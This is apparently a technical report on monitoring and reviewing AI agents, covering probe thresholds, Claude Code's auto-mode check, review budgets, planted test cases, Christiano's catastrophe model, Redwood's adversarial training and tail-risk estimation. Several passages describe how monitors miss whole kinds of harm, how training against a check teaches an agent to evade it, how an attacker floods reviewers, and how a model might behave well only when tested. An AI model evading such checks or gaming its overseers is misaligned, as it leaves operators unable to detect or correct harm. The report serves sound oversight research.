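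Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a real case of this. A probe had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction planted in material the agent read. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once in ten attempts. Gao labels the result insufficiently supported because it fell short of the minimum of 40 such cases set beforehand, but it is still a strong warning against judging a check by its AUROC. Two other monitors, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, caught 64% and 72% at the same intended false alarm rate.

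The false-alarm rate can also turn out higher than planned. Thresholds that Gao set for 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on new cases. In the running example, the operator would need at least 299 independent harmless tasks to show with 95% confidence that a threshold's false-alarm rate is 1% or less. Harmless tasks are plentiful, so this is easy to do, but the operator has to repeat it when the agent's work changes.

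False alarms also accumulate over a task. If the check flags each harmless action with an independent 1% probability, an operator that stopped the whole task at any flag would interrupt 39% of harmless 50-action tasks.

### When the check misses every case of one kind

The calculation with 90% sensitivity doesn't specify which harmful actions the check misses. Suppose the example service's harmful actions fall into ten equally common kinds. If the check misses one action in ten at random, it will catch some of every kind, and the operator will soon learn that each kind exists. If it instead catches every action of nine kinds and none of the tenth, its sensitivity is still 90%, but the tenth kind occurs about 36 times a year and is missed every time. The reviewers see only flagged actions, so they never encounter this kind and cannot correct it.

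Kramár and colleagues measured a miss rate very close to this extreme. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole request missed 14% of short attack requests. It missed 99% when similar requests formed a small part of a very long text, because the harmless material diluted the signal. An operator who tested only short requests would not have seen the problem.

Two remedies worked, but each had a drawback. Training a more elaborate probe on long texts cut its misses to about 1% but made training 22 times as expensive. Scoring the most suspicious passage instead of the average also cut misses sharply. Some versions missed none, but several of those flagged far too much, including one that flagged 82% of ordinary long requests. The probe the researchers selected kept both error rates low, at 3% and 1.2%.

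McKenzie and colleagues found smaller blind spots in their probe when they tested it on awkward cases written by hand. It classed a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes because of the word "emergency", and humour could lower its score for serious conversations.

In most of the Claude Code misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change without agreeing to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the checking model's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

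*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested that weakness with 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The check missed 81% of the actions that went too far. It also flagged 19.8% of the acceptable actions, according to the counts in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The likelihood ratio of a flag is therefore slightly below 1, so on these tasks a reviewer would have done as well by picking actions at random as by reviewing the flagged ones.

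Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the checking model, because Claude Code automatically allows some kinds of action, including edits to files inside the user's project. Those exemptions account for 51 of the 115 misses. An operator that exempts routine actions to save money has to be confident that those actions cannot do serious harm.

Anthropic later reported very different results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each of 1,053 paid testers was shown one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the automated check blocked 89.0%. Testers refused only six of the commands that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped to just 89.6%.

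This is good evidence that the check spots obvious danger better than a hurried user does. The test did not compare the check with a ten-minute review, and Anthropic, which was testing its own product, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that the check was better than constant requests for approval but pointed to the 11% it would have let through. The miss rate on the ambiguous tasks was 81%, so an operator needs to know which kind of case its own agent's harmful actions resemble before applying either figure.

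Developers can fix a blind spot once someone has found it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the check. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened check caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. The fix therefore worked on new attacks, at least those devised by the same testers.

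### Training against a check

An operator could use the check's flags to train the agent, penalising it for each one. This would provide a million automatic ratings a day instead of 10,000 careful ones. But the agent can avoid flags either by behaving well or by behaving badly in ways the check does not recognise, and this training would reward both equally.

Suppose training against the check that always misses the tenth kind of harm removes the other nine kinds completely. Serious harm then falls from once a day to once every ten days, which is a real gain. But all the remaining harm is of the tenth kind, so the check's sensitivity has dropped from 90% to zero, even though the check itself hasn't changed. An operator who saw that the check no longer caught anything, and still assumed 90% sensitivity, would conclude within days that the system was safe.

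Training may also make the tenth kind more common. If an agent saves time by skipping a safety step, and the check penalises only the obvious way of skipping it, the agent may learn a less obvious way that saves as much time. The game-playing agent did something similar when it kept returning to the one corner where its automated overseer was wrong. A diagram in Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) illustrates the general pattern, with the score on a stand-in measure still rising after independently judged quality has peaked.

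An operator can preserve more of one check's value by keeping it out of training and using it only for monitoring. This protection weakens if engineers keep adjusting the agent until the check stops flagging it, because they are then selecting for behavior the check misses. The other remedy, Christiano's, is to keep collecting human ratings as the agent changes and retrain the check on them. The overseer's daily verdicts can provide these ratings, but if they cover only flagged actions, they will include the check's false alarms and none of its misses.

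## Dividing a fixed review budget

The example service's overseer can review 10,000 actions a day, and the automated check gives every action a risk score. Reviewing only flagged actions catches the most harm but gives no information about what the check misses. Choosing actions at random gives each one the same chance of review but catches only 1% of the harm.

### Catching harm and measuring it

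An overseer who wants to catch as much harm as possible should rank actions by expected loss. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that action *i* is harmful and *L*ᵢ is the loss it would then cause, the rule is:

review the 10,000 actions with the highest *p*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ

A 2% chance of destroying a database worth $1 million has an expected loss of $20,000. It ranks far above a 50% chance of wrongly refunding $10, which has an expected loss of $5.

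An overseer who wants to know how much harm the system does in total needs a different rule. Every action must have some chance of an audit, and the overseer must know what that chance was. If *q*ᵢ is the probability of auditing action *i* and *H*ᵢ is the harm the audit finds, which is zero for a harmless action, then:

estimated total harm = the sum of *H*ᵢ ÷ *q*ᵢ over all audited actions

Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. A harmful action found in an audit counts 990 times if it had a 1 in 990 chance of being audited, to make up for similar actions that nobody audited. Over many samples, the estimate averages to the true total. The formula doesn't work with the first rule because that rule gives most actions no chance of an audit.

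*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) calls the two aims active search and active surveying. It shows that the likeliest target is certain to be the best choice only for the last review. For example, an overseer might have two reviews and three actions to choose from. Two of the actions are nearly identical and are either both harmful or both harmless, with a 30% chance of harm. The third is unrelated and has a 40% chance of harm. Starting with the unrelated action finds 0.7 harmful actions on average. Starting with one of the pair finds 0.88, if the overseer then reviews its twin when the first is harmful and the unrelated action when it is not.

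The IRS, the American tax authority, audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. In a separate programme, it audits high-risk returns to collect unpaid tax. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one programme could do both. Using the random audits from 2006 to 2014, they simulated an agency that could audit 600 returns a year out of more than 10,000.

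| How the simulated agency chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Average bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| At random, favouring high-risk returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |

The method in the last row groups returns by predicted risk and draws more often from the riskier groups. Each return keeps a known chance of an audit, so the agency can weight the results as above. This method found almost as much unpaid tax as the first method and removed nearly all the bias, but its estimates varied more from sample to sample. For unaudited returns, the first method had to rely on predictions from a model trained mostly on returns that were predicted to be bad.

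This is encouraging for operators whose systems fail often. Nearly half of the simulated random audits found at least $200 of unpaid tax, so even 600 audits provided plenty of cases to learn from. By contrast, a random sample of 600 actions from the example service would almost never include a seriously harmful one.

### Reviewing important decisions more often

Christiano argues for favouring important decisions when training a system whose rewards vary by orders of magnitude. A user might pay one cent to change some decisions and $10,000 to change others. If both kinds are about equally common, training can practically ignore the small ones. If small decisions are far more common, they may matter as much in total, and the system has to do well on both. Christiano would then use a form of importance sampling, including the important decisions in training more often than they occur and reducing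 their rewards by the same factor so that the total stays correct.

The same reasoning applies to reviews. Suppose a mistake would cost $1 on 998,999 of the service's daily actions, $1,000 on another 1,000, and $1 million on the last one. Each group has about $1 million at stake. A uniform 1% audit would cover about ten of the $1,000 actions and have a 99% chance of missing the $1 million action. If the overseer instead reviews the $1 million action and all of the $1,000 ones, 8,999 of the 10,000 reviews remain for the $1 actions, and their audit rate falls only from 1% to 0.9%.

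This works because the operator can often see what is at stake in an action before anyone knows whether it is a mistake. A payment system, for example, records the amount of a transfer. But an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy may also label its action as low-stakes, so the operator needs to get this information from a source other than the agent.

Christiano doubts that importance sampling is enough for decisions that are very rare and very important, because the system still has few examples to learn from. Lessons from smaller decisions help to the extent that they carry over. He also suggests simulations, but expects some fundamental limits on how well any method can do.

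A review also has to change the outcome to be worth its cost. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank a language model's answers by this formula:

review value = risk × ease of correction × impact ÷ review cost

One test compared ranking answers for review by risk alone with ranking them by review value. It used 720 answers to questions about financial and scientific texts, half of which had been made wrong on purpose. With 144 reviews, both rankings found almost the same number of wrong answers. But ranking by review value found about 102 that a reviewer could correct from the available evidence, compared with about 43 for ranking by risk alone.

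Despite this gain, the total of unreviewed errors, weighted by severity, rose across the runs. In one run, every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence went unreviewed, because the formula treated such errors as hard to correct. Park and colleagues also chose the values for impact and ease of correction themselves, by type of error.

How easily a reviewer can correct an agent's action depends mainly on timing. A reviewer can block a database deletion without knowing how to do the agent's task properly, but only before the deletion takes effect. An operator that wants to prevent irreversible harm should therefore review irreversible actions first and leave reversible ones for later.

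Ranking reviews by expected savings per minute can also mislead when some reviews take longer than others. With an hour left, an overseer might choose between a ten-minute review expected to save $200 and a one-hour review expected to save $900. The short review saves more per minute, but starting with it leaves too little time for the long one. Computer scientists call finding the best combination a knapsack problem. With 10,000 short reviews to allocate, ranking by savings per minute comes very close to the best answer.

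### Informative cases and dangerous ones

Active learning is a family of methods in which a learning system chooses which cases people should label. Its purpose is to improve the model with as few labels as possible. In the simplest version, uncertainty sampling, the system asks about the case whose predicted probability is closest to one half:

choose the case with the smallest |*p*ᵢ − ½|

Under this rule, the overseer at the example service would review the $10 refund with a 50% chance of being wrong rather than the database action with a 2% chance of disaster. The overseer would also skip an action to which the model assigns a 95% chance of harm, since the verdict would probably confirm the model's prediction. The overseer should stop that action even if nobody learns anything from reviewing it.

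When every action's probability of harm is well below one half, the action closest to one half is also the most likely to be harmful. Uncertainty sampling then selects the same actions as a search for harm would, except that it ignores the size of the loss. Probabilities are usually this low at the example service, where even a flagged action has only about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being harmful.

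Neither method finds harmful actions to which the model confidently assigns low risk scores, because those actions are neither at the top of the risk ranking nor near the middle of the probability scale. Garnett and colleagues note that reviews can serve a search or a survey very well and still leave the model's predictions uncertain or wrong for large parts of the data. The overseer therefore needs to select some reviews without using the model's scores.

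### Splitting reviews between flagged and random actions

If reviewers never misjudge a case, moving 1,000 of the 10,000 reviews from flagged actions to random unflagged ones lowers the share of harm caught from 90% to about 81%. The loss is smaller if the overseer skips the flags with the lowest scores.

The table compares this split with three others. The last column gives the typical error (standard deviation) of a one-day estimate of the number of harmful actions, assuming the true average is one a day.

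| Reviews of flagged actions | Random reviews of unflagged actions | Harm caught | Typical error of a one-day estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 90% | No estimate for unflagged actions |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 81% | 10 |
| 2,300 | 7,700 | 21% | 4 |
| 100 | 9,900 (a uniform 1% audit) | 1% | 10 |

The third row is the best split for estimation. When losses are equal, the ideal audit probability is proportional to the square root of the probability of harm. Flagged actions are about 890 times as likely to be harmful as unflagged ones, so an overseer should audit them about 30 times as often. An overseer who only wants to catch harm, rather than estimate it, would audit only flagged actions.

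By this measure, the 9,000/1,000 split is as accurate as the uniform audit, and it catches 81 times as much harm. But its random reviews include a missed harmful action only about once in 27 years, and the estimate then counts that action 990 times. In nearly every year, the estimate would be slightly too low and look stable.

Random reviews that find no harm are therefore weak evidence that the check works. After 30 days and 30,000 clean reviews, the harm rate among unflagged actions could still be as high as one in 10,000, by the rule of three. With 990,000 unflagged actions a day, up to about 99 harmful actions could be missed daily. If the check flags 0.9 harmful actions a day, its sensitivity could be anywhere from under 1% to 100%. Confirming a sensitivity of 90% would take about 30 million clean reviews of unflagged actions, or 81 years at 1,000 a day.

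Random reviews are much better at finding a large blind spot. If the check missed 1,000 harmful actions a day, 1,000 random reviews would include about one of them each day, and three days of reviews would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The reviews also supply examples for retraining and give every action some chance of being audited, which helps with deterrence.

Random reviews are more informative when the overseer knows the stakes of each action. About 8,000 of the service's daily actions would be irreversible at the rate Anthropic estimated for its own customers. Suppose serious harm could come only from those actions, and the overseer drew all 1,000 random reviews from the ones that weren't flagged. If the reviews found no harm for thirty days, the upper bound on missed harm would be about 0.8 actions a day instead of 99. This bound would not cover harm from actions classed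 as reversible.

### Partial verification

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they evaluate a screening test. Patients who test positive usually get a definitive examination, but most patients who test negative do not. Researchers who leave out the patients without a definitive result overestimate the test's sensitivity, an error that *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls partial verification bias. An overseer who reviews only flagged actions has an extreme form of this problem. The check has caught every harmful action they find, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%.

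*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the usual correction with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Based on the biopsied patients alone, the scan's sensitivity appears to be 50/55, or 91%.

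Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%. The overseer uses the same weighting by audit probability to estimate total harm.

The correction becomes unreliable when few missed cases turn up. With two cancers among the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after finding no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

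Rare harm makes this instability far worse. Over 30 days of the 9,000/1,000 split, the example service has a weighted total of about 27 harmful flagged actions. If the random reviews find no missed harmful action, the check's estimated sensitivity is 100%. If they find one, it has a weight of 990, and the estimate drops to 27/1,017, or under 3%.

Examining a random sample of negative results is still good practice when the condition is common enough. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* describes a screening programme for rheumatic heart disease that gave a confirmatory heart scan to every child who screened positive and to a stratified random sample of the others. The researchers then estimated the missing diagnoses statistically. For one-in-a-million events, however, the operator needs a supply of cases it already knows to be harmful.

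### Planted test cases

An operator can create test cases by inserting known harmful actions into the stream, with safeguards that prevent them from taking effect. Running these actions through the automated check measures its sensitivity, and adding them to the review queue tests whether human reviewers recognise harm. Reid and colleagues recommend testing reviewers this way and suggest using synthetic failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses.

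Planting 100 cases among the 10,000 flagged actions each day would displace only 1% of the real flags. Each of the 208 reviewers would see a planted case about once every two shifts, compared with one real case every 231 shifts. If reviewers caught every planted case for three days, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence that they recognise at least 99% of cases like these.

Airports have done this for years with Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. The system tells screeners immediately when they spot a planted image. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport.

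That figure applies to planted images. The same study sampled 600 of them to measure how often they contained visual artefacts or showed unrealistic situations. Either could reveal that an image was planted, and screeners would then do better on planted images than on real weapons. A reviewer of agent actions might similarly notice that staged attacks all use the same customer name or come from newly created accounts.

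The choice of cases is a more serious limit. If the operator plants only kinds of harm that the check always catches, the check's measured sensitivity will be 100%, whatever its true sensitivity. Planting more cases of the same kinds makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate. Operators can widen the range by adding real incidents and attacks devised by outsiders, but they still can't plant kinds of failure that no one has thought of.

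### Reviewers who rarely see a real case

Psychologists have found that people often miss targets because they are rare. In a typical experiment, someone looks for a letter T among many Ls or for a weapon in an X-ray image, and the researchers vary how often one is present. As targets become rare, miss rates can rise from about 10% to 30% or 40%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not change significantly. Both professionals and novices showed the effect. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the estimated average effect may be too high.

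Expertise alone is unlikely to solve the problem. A skilled reviewer may still approve a suspicious action because the last thousand suspicious actions were harmless. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) proposes another explanation, based on a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. If wandering attention is the main cause, shorter shifts and more varied work might help.

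Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. They suggest that people who are constantly told nothing was there learn not to expect anything. An operator that told its reviewers the outcome of every flag would risk the same effect.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one research team tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only short periods of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, and they also increased false alarms.

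Planted cases may therefore improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added targets to a search task and told participants afterwards where each one had been. In an experiment with eye tracking, this raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common rather than from the feedback.

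But the improvement did not extend to targets that looked different. When people searched for both T and O and researchers planted only one of the letters, people found that letter more often and the other no more often than before. Their eye movements may explain this, because they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often. By analogy, planting deleted databases could make reviewers better at spotting deletions but no better at spotting disguised security flaws.

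By a rough calculation, if reviewers recognised 68% of harmful actions, reviewing all the flags would catch 61% of the harm. Suppose 1,000 planted cases a day replaced a tenth of those reviews and raised recognition to 75.6%, as in the experiment. The overseer would still catch 61%, because the improvement would make up for the lost reviews. The operator would, however, gain a running measurement of its reviewers' performance.

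These experiments are only a rough guide to reviewing agents. A careful review takes ten minutes, while searching a picture takes seconds, and the extra time may reduce misses. But harm is also much rarer in agent reviews, which may increase misses. Most of the rare targets in Caruso and colleagues' analysis appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, while a reviewer at the example service would find harm in about one flag in 11,000.

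### How many reviews one person can do

Reviewers may also get worse over the course of a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first *C* cases and then gradually deteriorates. After ℓ cases, the chance of a correct judgement is:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

The reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each case beyond *C*, until it reaches 20%. The study simulated this reviewer on 125 coding agent actions that one author had labelled by hand. The set was deliberately weighted toward hard cases. With a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of the actions to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating every action let 57% through.

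An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard escalated most routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. A guard that escalated only about a quarter of routine actions blocked the attack until the attacker added around 100 harmless ones.

The study assumes the shape of the decline as reviewers tire, and the advantage of escalating less follows from that assumption. The results therefore don't show how quickly real reviewers tire. The study acknowledges this and calls for an experiment with people.

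Its measurement of disagreement also involved no people, only a language model that labelled the 125 actions three times, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict compliance reviewer. Agreement between the three sets of labels was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. If human reviewers differ as much, some apparent misses will be differences of opinion, so planted cases should be ones that any competent reviewer would reject.

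The model still helps set a workload. At the example service, each reviewer handles 48 flags a day. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would judge about 88% of those flags correctly on average, so the overseer would catch about 80% of the harm instead of 90%. If a stricter threshold halved the number of flags and reduced the check's sensitivity to 85%, each reviewer would have 24 cases, all within capacity. Under these assumptions, the overseer would catch 85% of the harm, more than before, while reviewing half as many actions.

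Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. They would also have people make some decisions themselves, so that reviewers keep their skills. An operator that sets a limit has to decide in advance what happens to flagged actions once reviewers reach it. Holding the actions delays customers, but releasing them without review gives an attacker a reason to flood the queue.

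## Looking for rare failures before deployment

An operator can plant harmful actions in the review queue only if someone has already thought of them. Before deployment, testers can look for harmful actions nobody has thought of by inventing situations, running the system in them and asking the overseer to judge the system's actions. This puts no customers at risk, and testers don't have to wait for a one-in-a-million action because they can choose situations in which the system is likely to fail.

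Each failure found before deployment gives developers an example to train on, but it doesn't show how often the system would fail that way in use. Estimating that frequency takes different methods, most of them developed for language models only since 2024.

### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano described the training problem in a model he called learning with catastrophes, where a catastrophe is an event so bad that it must not happen even once. An agent goes through a series of episodes. Each one leaves a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and earns a reward between 0 and 1. The model adds these rules:

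- During training, a judge can say whether any transcript is catastrophic, including transcripts that testers have invented.
- During real episodes, the agent cannot consult the judge, because there is no time to review an action before it takes effect.
- If a real episode ever produces a catastrophic transcript, the agent fails immediately.

The judge does the overseer's job before deployment. In the example service, the overseer would use all 10,000 daily reviews on invented actions before the service opened, instead of sampling real ones. A month of this would produce 300,000 careful verdicts for training, and testers could design every case to probe a suspected weakness.

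Christiano wanted the judge to condemn a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have handled them. A person could judge a weak system. But a powerful system might do something disastrous that looks harmless to a person, so to judge such a system he wanted a team of people and AI systems that was more competent than the agent being trained.

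If verdicts and computing were unlimited, the developer could make the agent safe by repeating this procedure before every real episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and have the judge examine each transcript.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. If none is, start the real episode.

The procedure ends if the agent can learn. The number of catastrophes it must produce is at most the number of examples needed to learn the best catastrophe-free behaviour plus the number of episodes. The judge rates every bad decision the search finds, all of them in tests, whereas a 1% audit leaves most bad decisions unrated.

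Step 1 is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible messages of just ten pieces, and an agent may read thousands of pieces during one task.

### An adversary in place of exhaustive search

Adversarial training uses an adversary instead of an exhaustive search. In Christiano's version, the adversary is a second AI system that plays the part of the environment and tries to lead the agent into a catastrophe. Each time it succeeds, it receives a reward of +1 and the agent receives −1 for the same transcript. The real episode begins once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row.

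If that number is 10,000, a clean series uses up a full day of the overseer's reviews. By the rule of three, it shows with 95% confidence that this adversary succeeds in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 attempts. To apply that bound to the real world, the developer has to assume that the adversary finds failures at least as often as they would occur there.

Christiano did not think this assumption would hold without further help. He imagined a system whose *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A month of searching would reach about the 21st failure, but the 30th would take 34 years. The world is much more complex than any training process, so it will trigger some failures that testers never reached.

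He suggested several ways to help the adversary. Tools that interpret the agent's internal workings could point it towards likely failures. The adversary could also be credited with a success if the agent only began to reason in a way that would lead to catastrophe elsewhere. Or it could alter the agent's internal computation directly, within limits, since an adversary with too much control could make any agent fail. Researchers have since tried something like this last idea under the name latent adversarial training.

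Christiano also narrowed the aim to ruling out malign failures, in which a system stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. He called a failure benign if the system meets something new and handles it badly. He thought developers might be able to rule out malign failures even in the worst case, but that ruling out all benign ones was neither necessary nor possible. An operator concerned with irreversible harm can't dismiss benign failures as easily, because an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy could permanently delete its records.

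The model also depends on the assumption that some agents never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is a strong assumption. Suppose the judge condemns every transcript in which a customer's records are lost. If the data centre burns down regardless of what the agent does, no agent can pass. Avoiding this problem requires either limiting what environments can do or letting the judge consider the agent's decisions as well as the outcome. Christiano's requirement of a bad decision points to the second option. Training then aims for an agent that never knowingly takes a disastrous action, though disasters could still happen.

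Shah was also unsure whether developers needed to train against catastrophes explicitly. He thought even an agent of modest ability would know enough to avoid them if it was disposed to accept human correction. He still supported the research, because stronger guarantees would be better.

### The injury experiment of 2022

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried adversarial training in a project that Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe a situation much like the example service's, in which people can closely examine tens of thousands of outputs during training but not hundreds of millions in deployment. Ziegler told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the trained system therefore has to be right every time, or very nearly.

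The researchers used injuries in fan fiction as their example of a catastrophe, because ordinary people can recognise an injury even though no formula can define it. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced a physical injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the language model proposed another sentence. The researchers counted any injury that the classifier missed as a catastrophe.

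After training the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, the team attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each.

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand and could see how the classifier scored them.
2. Another language model, GPT-3, reworded successful attacks, and people checked whether the new versions still described injuries.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

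The classifier rejected any sentence to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. This strict threshold also excluded about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet human raters found the accepted stories almost as good as unfiltered ones. After a false alarm, the system only had to try again. At the example service, a check that flagged a quarter of harmless actions would send reviewers 250,000 cases a day, so this approach suits only work that the agent can redo automatically.

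Adversarial training made new failures harder to find. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to defeat the original classifier and 26 minutes to defeat the final one. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes, respectively. In the conference version's abstract, Ziegler and colleagues say the time without the tool tripled, which is within the margin of error of 1.5 to 3.5 times.

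The classifier showed no visible improvement on ordinary stories. People identified 2,447 injuries among about 100,000 new passages. The original and final classifiers each missed two, a sensitivity of about 99.9%, which Ziegler and colleagues attribute largely to the strict threshold. With so few misses, the test could not have shown even a halving of the miss rate.

Later that year, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* conceded that the first announcement had been too positive and that the project had fallen well short of its aim, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. With the attack tool, one researcher took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious and would have let it through.

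Redwood Research offers several explanations. The team told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote about borderline injuries, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The team updated the classifier only once during the final round, which let contractors reuse simple tricks. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of injuries in general. If so, the longer attack times overstate how much safer it had become.

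The choice of task mattered too. A small model can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, so a larger model would do better without teaching researchers much about safety. Redwood would rather study catastrophes that take skill, such as an AI system breaking into the data centre it runs in. With the right training, a system capable of that should easily be able to avoid doing it. Redwood did not treat its result as evidence that adversarial training fails, because mistakes in the training process could explain it. The organisation then moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could score.

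Developers now run similar rounds of attack and repair on working safeguards, as Anthropic did after Apollo Research's attacks on Claude Code's check.

Ziegler suggested to Filan that the two measurements in the experiment correspond to two ways a system might behave well in training and badly afterwards. It might wait for a clear sign of deployment, which attackers can try to imitate. Or it might fail at random, so rarely that tests would probably miss it but often enough to happen in a large deployment. The time people take to find an attack doesn't measure the risk of random failure.

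### How importance sampling works

Testers can also use importance sampling to estimate a very small probability. They sample from a different model that fails much more often, then correct for the difference between the two models.

Let *t*(*x*) be the probability that the tested model gives answer *x* to a certain request, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The probability of a harmful answer is the sum over all possible answers:

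P(harm) = Σ *t*(*x*) × *h*(*x*)

Now take a second, unsafe model that gives answer *x* with probability *u*(*x*). Multiplying and dividing each term by *u*(*x*) changes nothing:

P(harm) = Σ *u*(*x*) × [*t*(*x*) ÷ *u*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

This is an average over the unsafe model's answers, so testers can estimate it by drawing *n* answers from that model, giving each harmful one a weight of *t*(*x*) ÷ *u*(*x*), adding up the weights and dividing by *n*. Over many repetitions, the estimates average to the true probability, as long as the unsafe model can produce every harmful answer the tested model can. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator corrects for uneven audit rates similarly.

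Language models suit this method because they assign a probability to every possible next word piece. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in an answer gives *t*(*x*), even for an answer that the tested model would almost never produce.

Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a live database in a certain situation, using either command A (1 in 10 million) or command B (9 in 10 million). An unsafe version of the agent uses A 1% of the time and B 9% of the time. Testers weight each deletion by the original agent's probability of using that command divided by the unsafe version's, which is 1/100,000 for both commands. A thousand runs of the unsafe version contain about 100 deletions, whose weights add up to about 0.001. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of one in a million for the original agent. Testers would need about 100 million runs of the original agent to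 see 100 deletions.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the unsafe version rarely fails in the way the tested model usually does. Suppose the unsafe version uses A 10% of the time but B only once in 100,000 runs. About 99% of 1,000-run batches would contain no B and give an estimate of about one in 10 million, which is ten times too low. The estimate would also look stable, because every batch would contain plenty of A. In the remaining 1% of batches, a single B would make the estimate about 90 times too high. A few large losses cause the same instability in an ordinary audit, but here it comes from the testers' poor choice of substitute.

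### What 10,000 answers reveal

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it uses a single answer per request. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without any special wording to defeat the safety training. Each model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word piece, and also 10,000 times with the usual randomness. A separate AI model judged whether each answer was harmful.

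| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An operator who chose between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the basis of single answers would have had no reason to prefer either.

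The figures in the last column depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. If it mislabeled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, those errors alone would cause about 63% of requests to be counted as having a harmful answer. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs less often than that, though it may make more mistakes on other models' answers.

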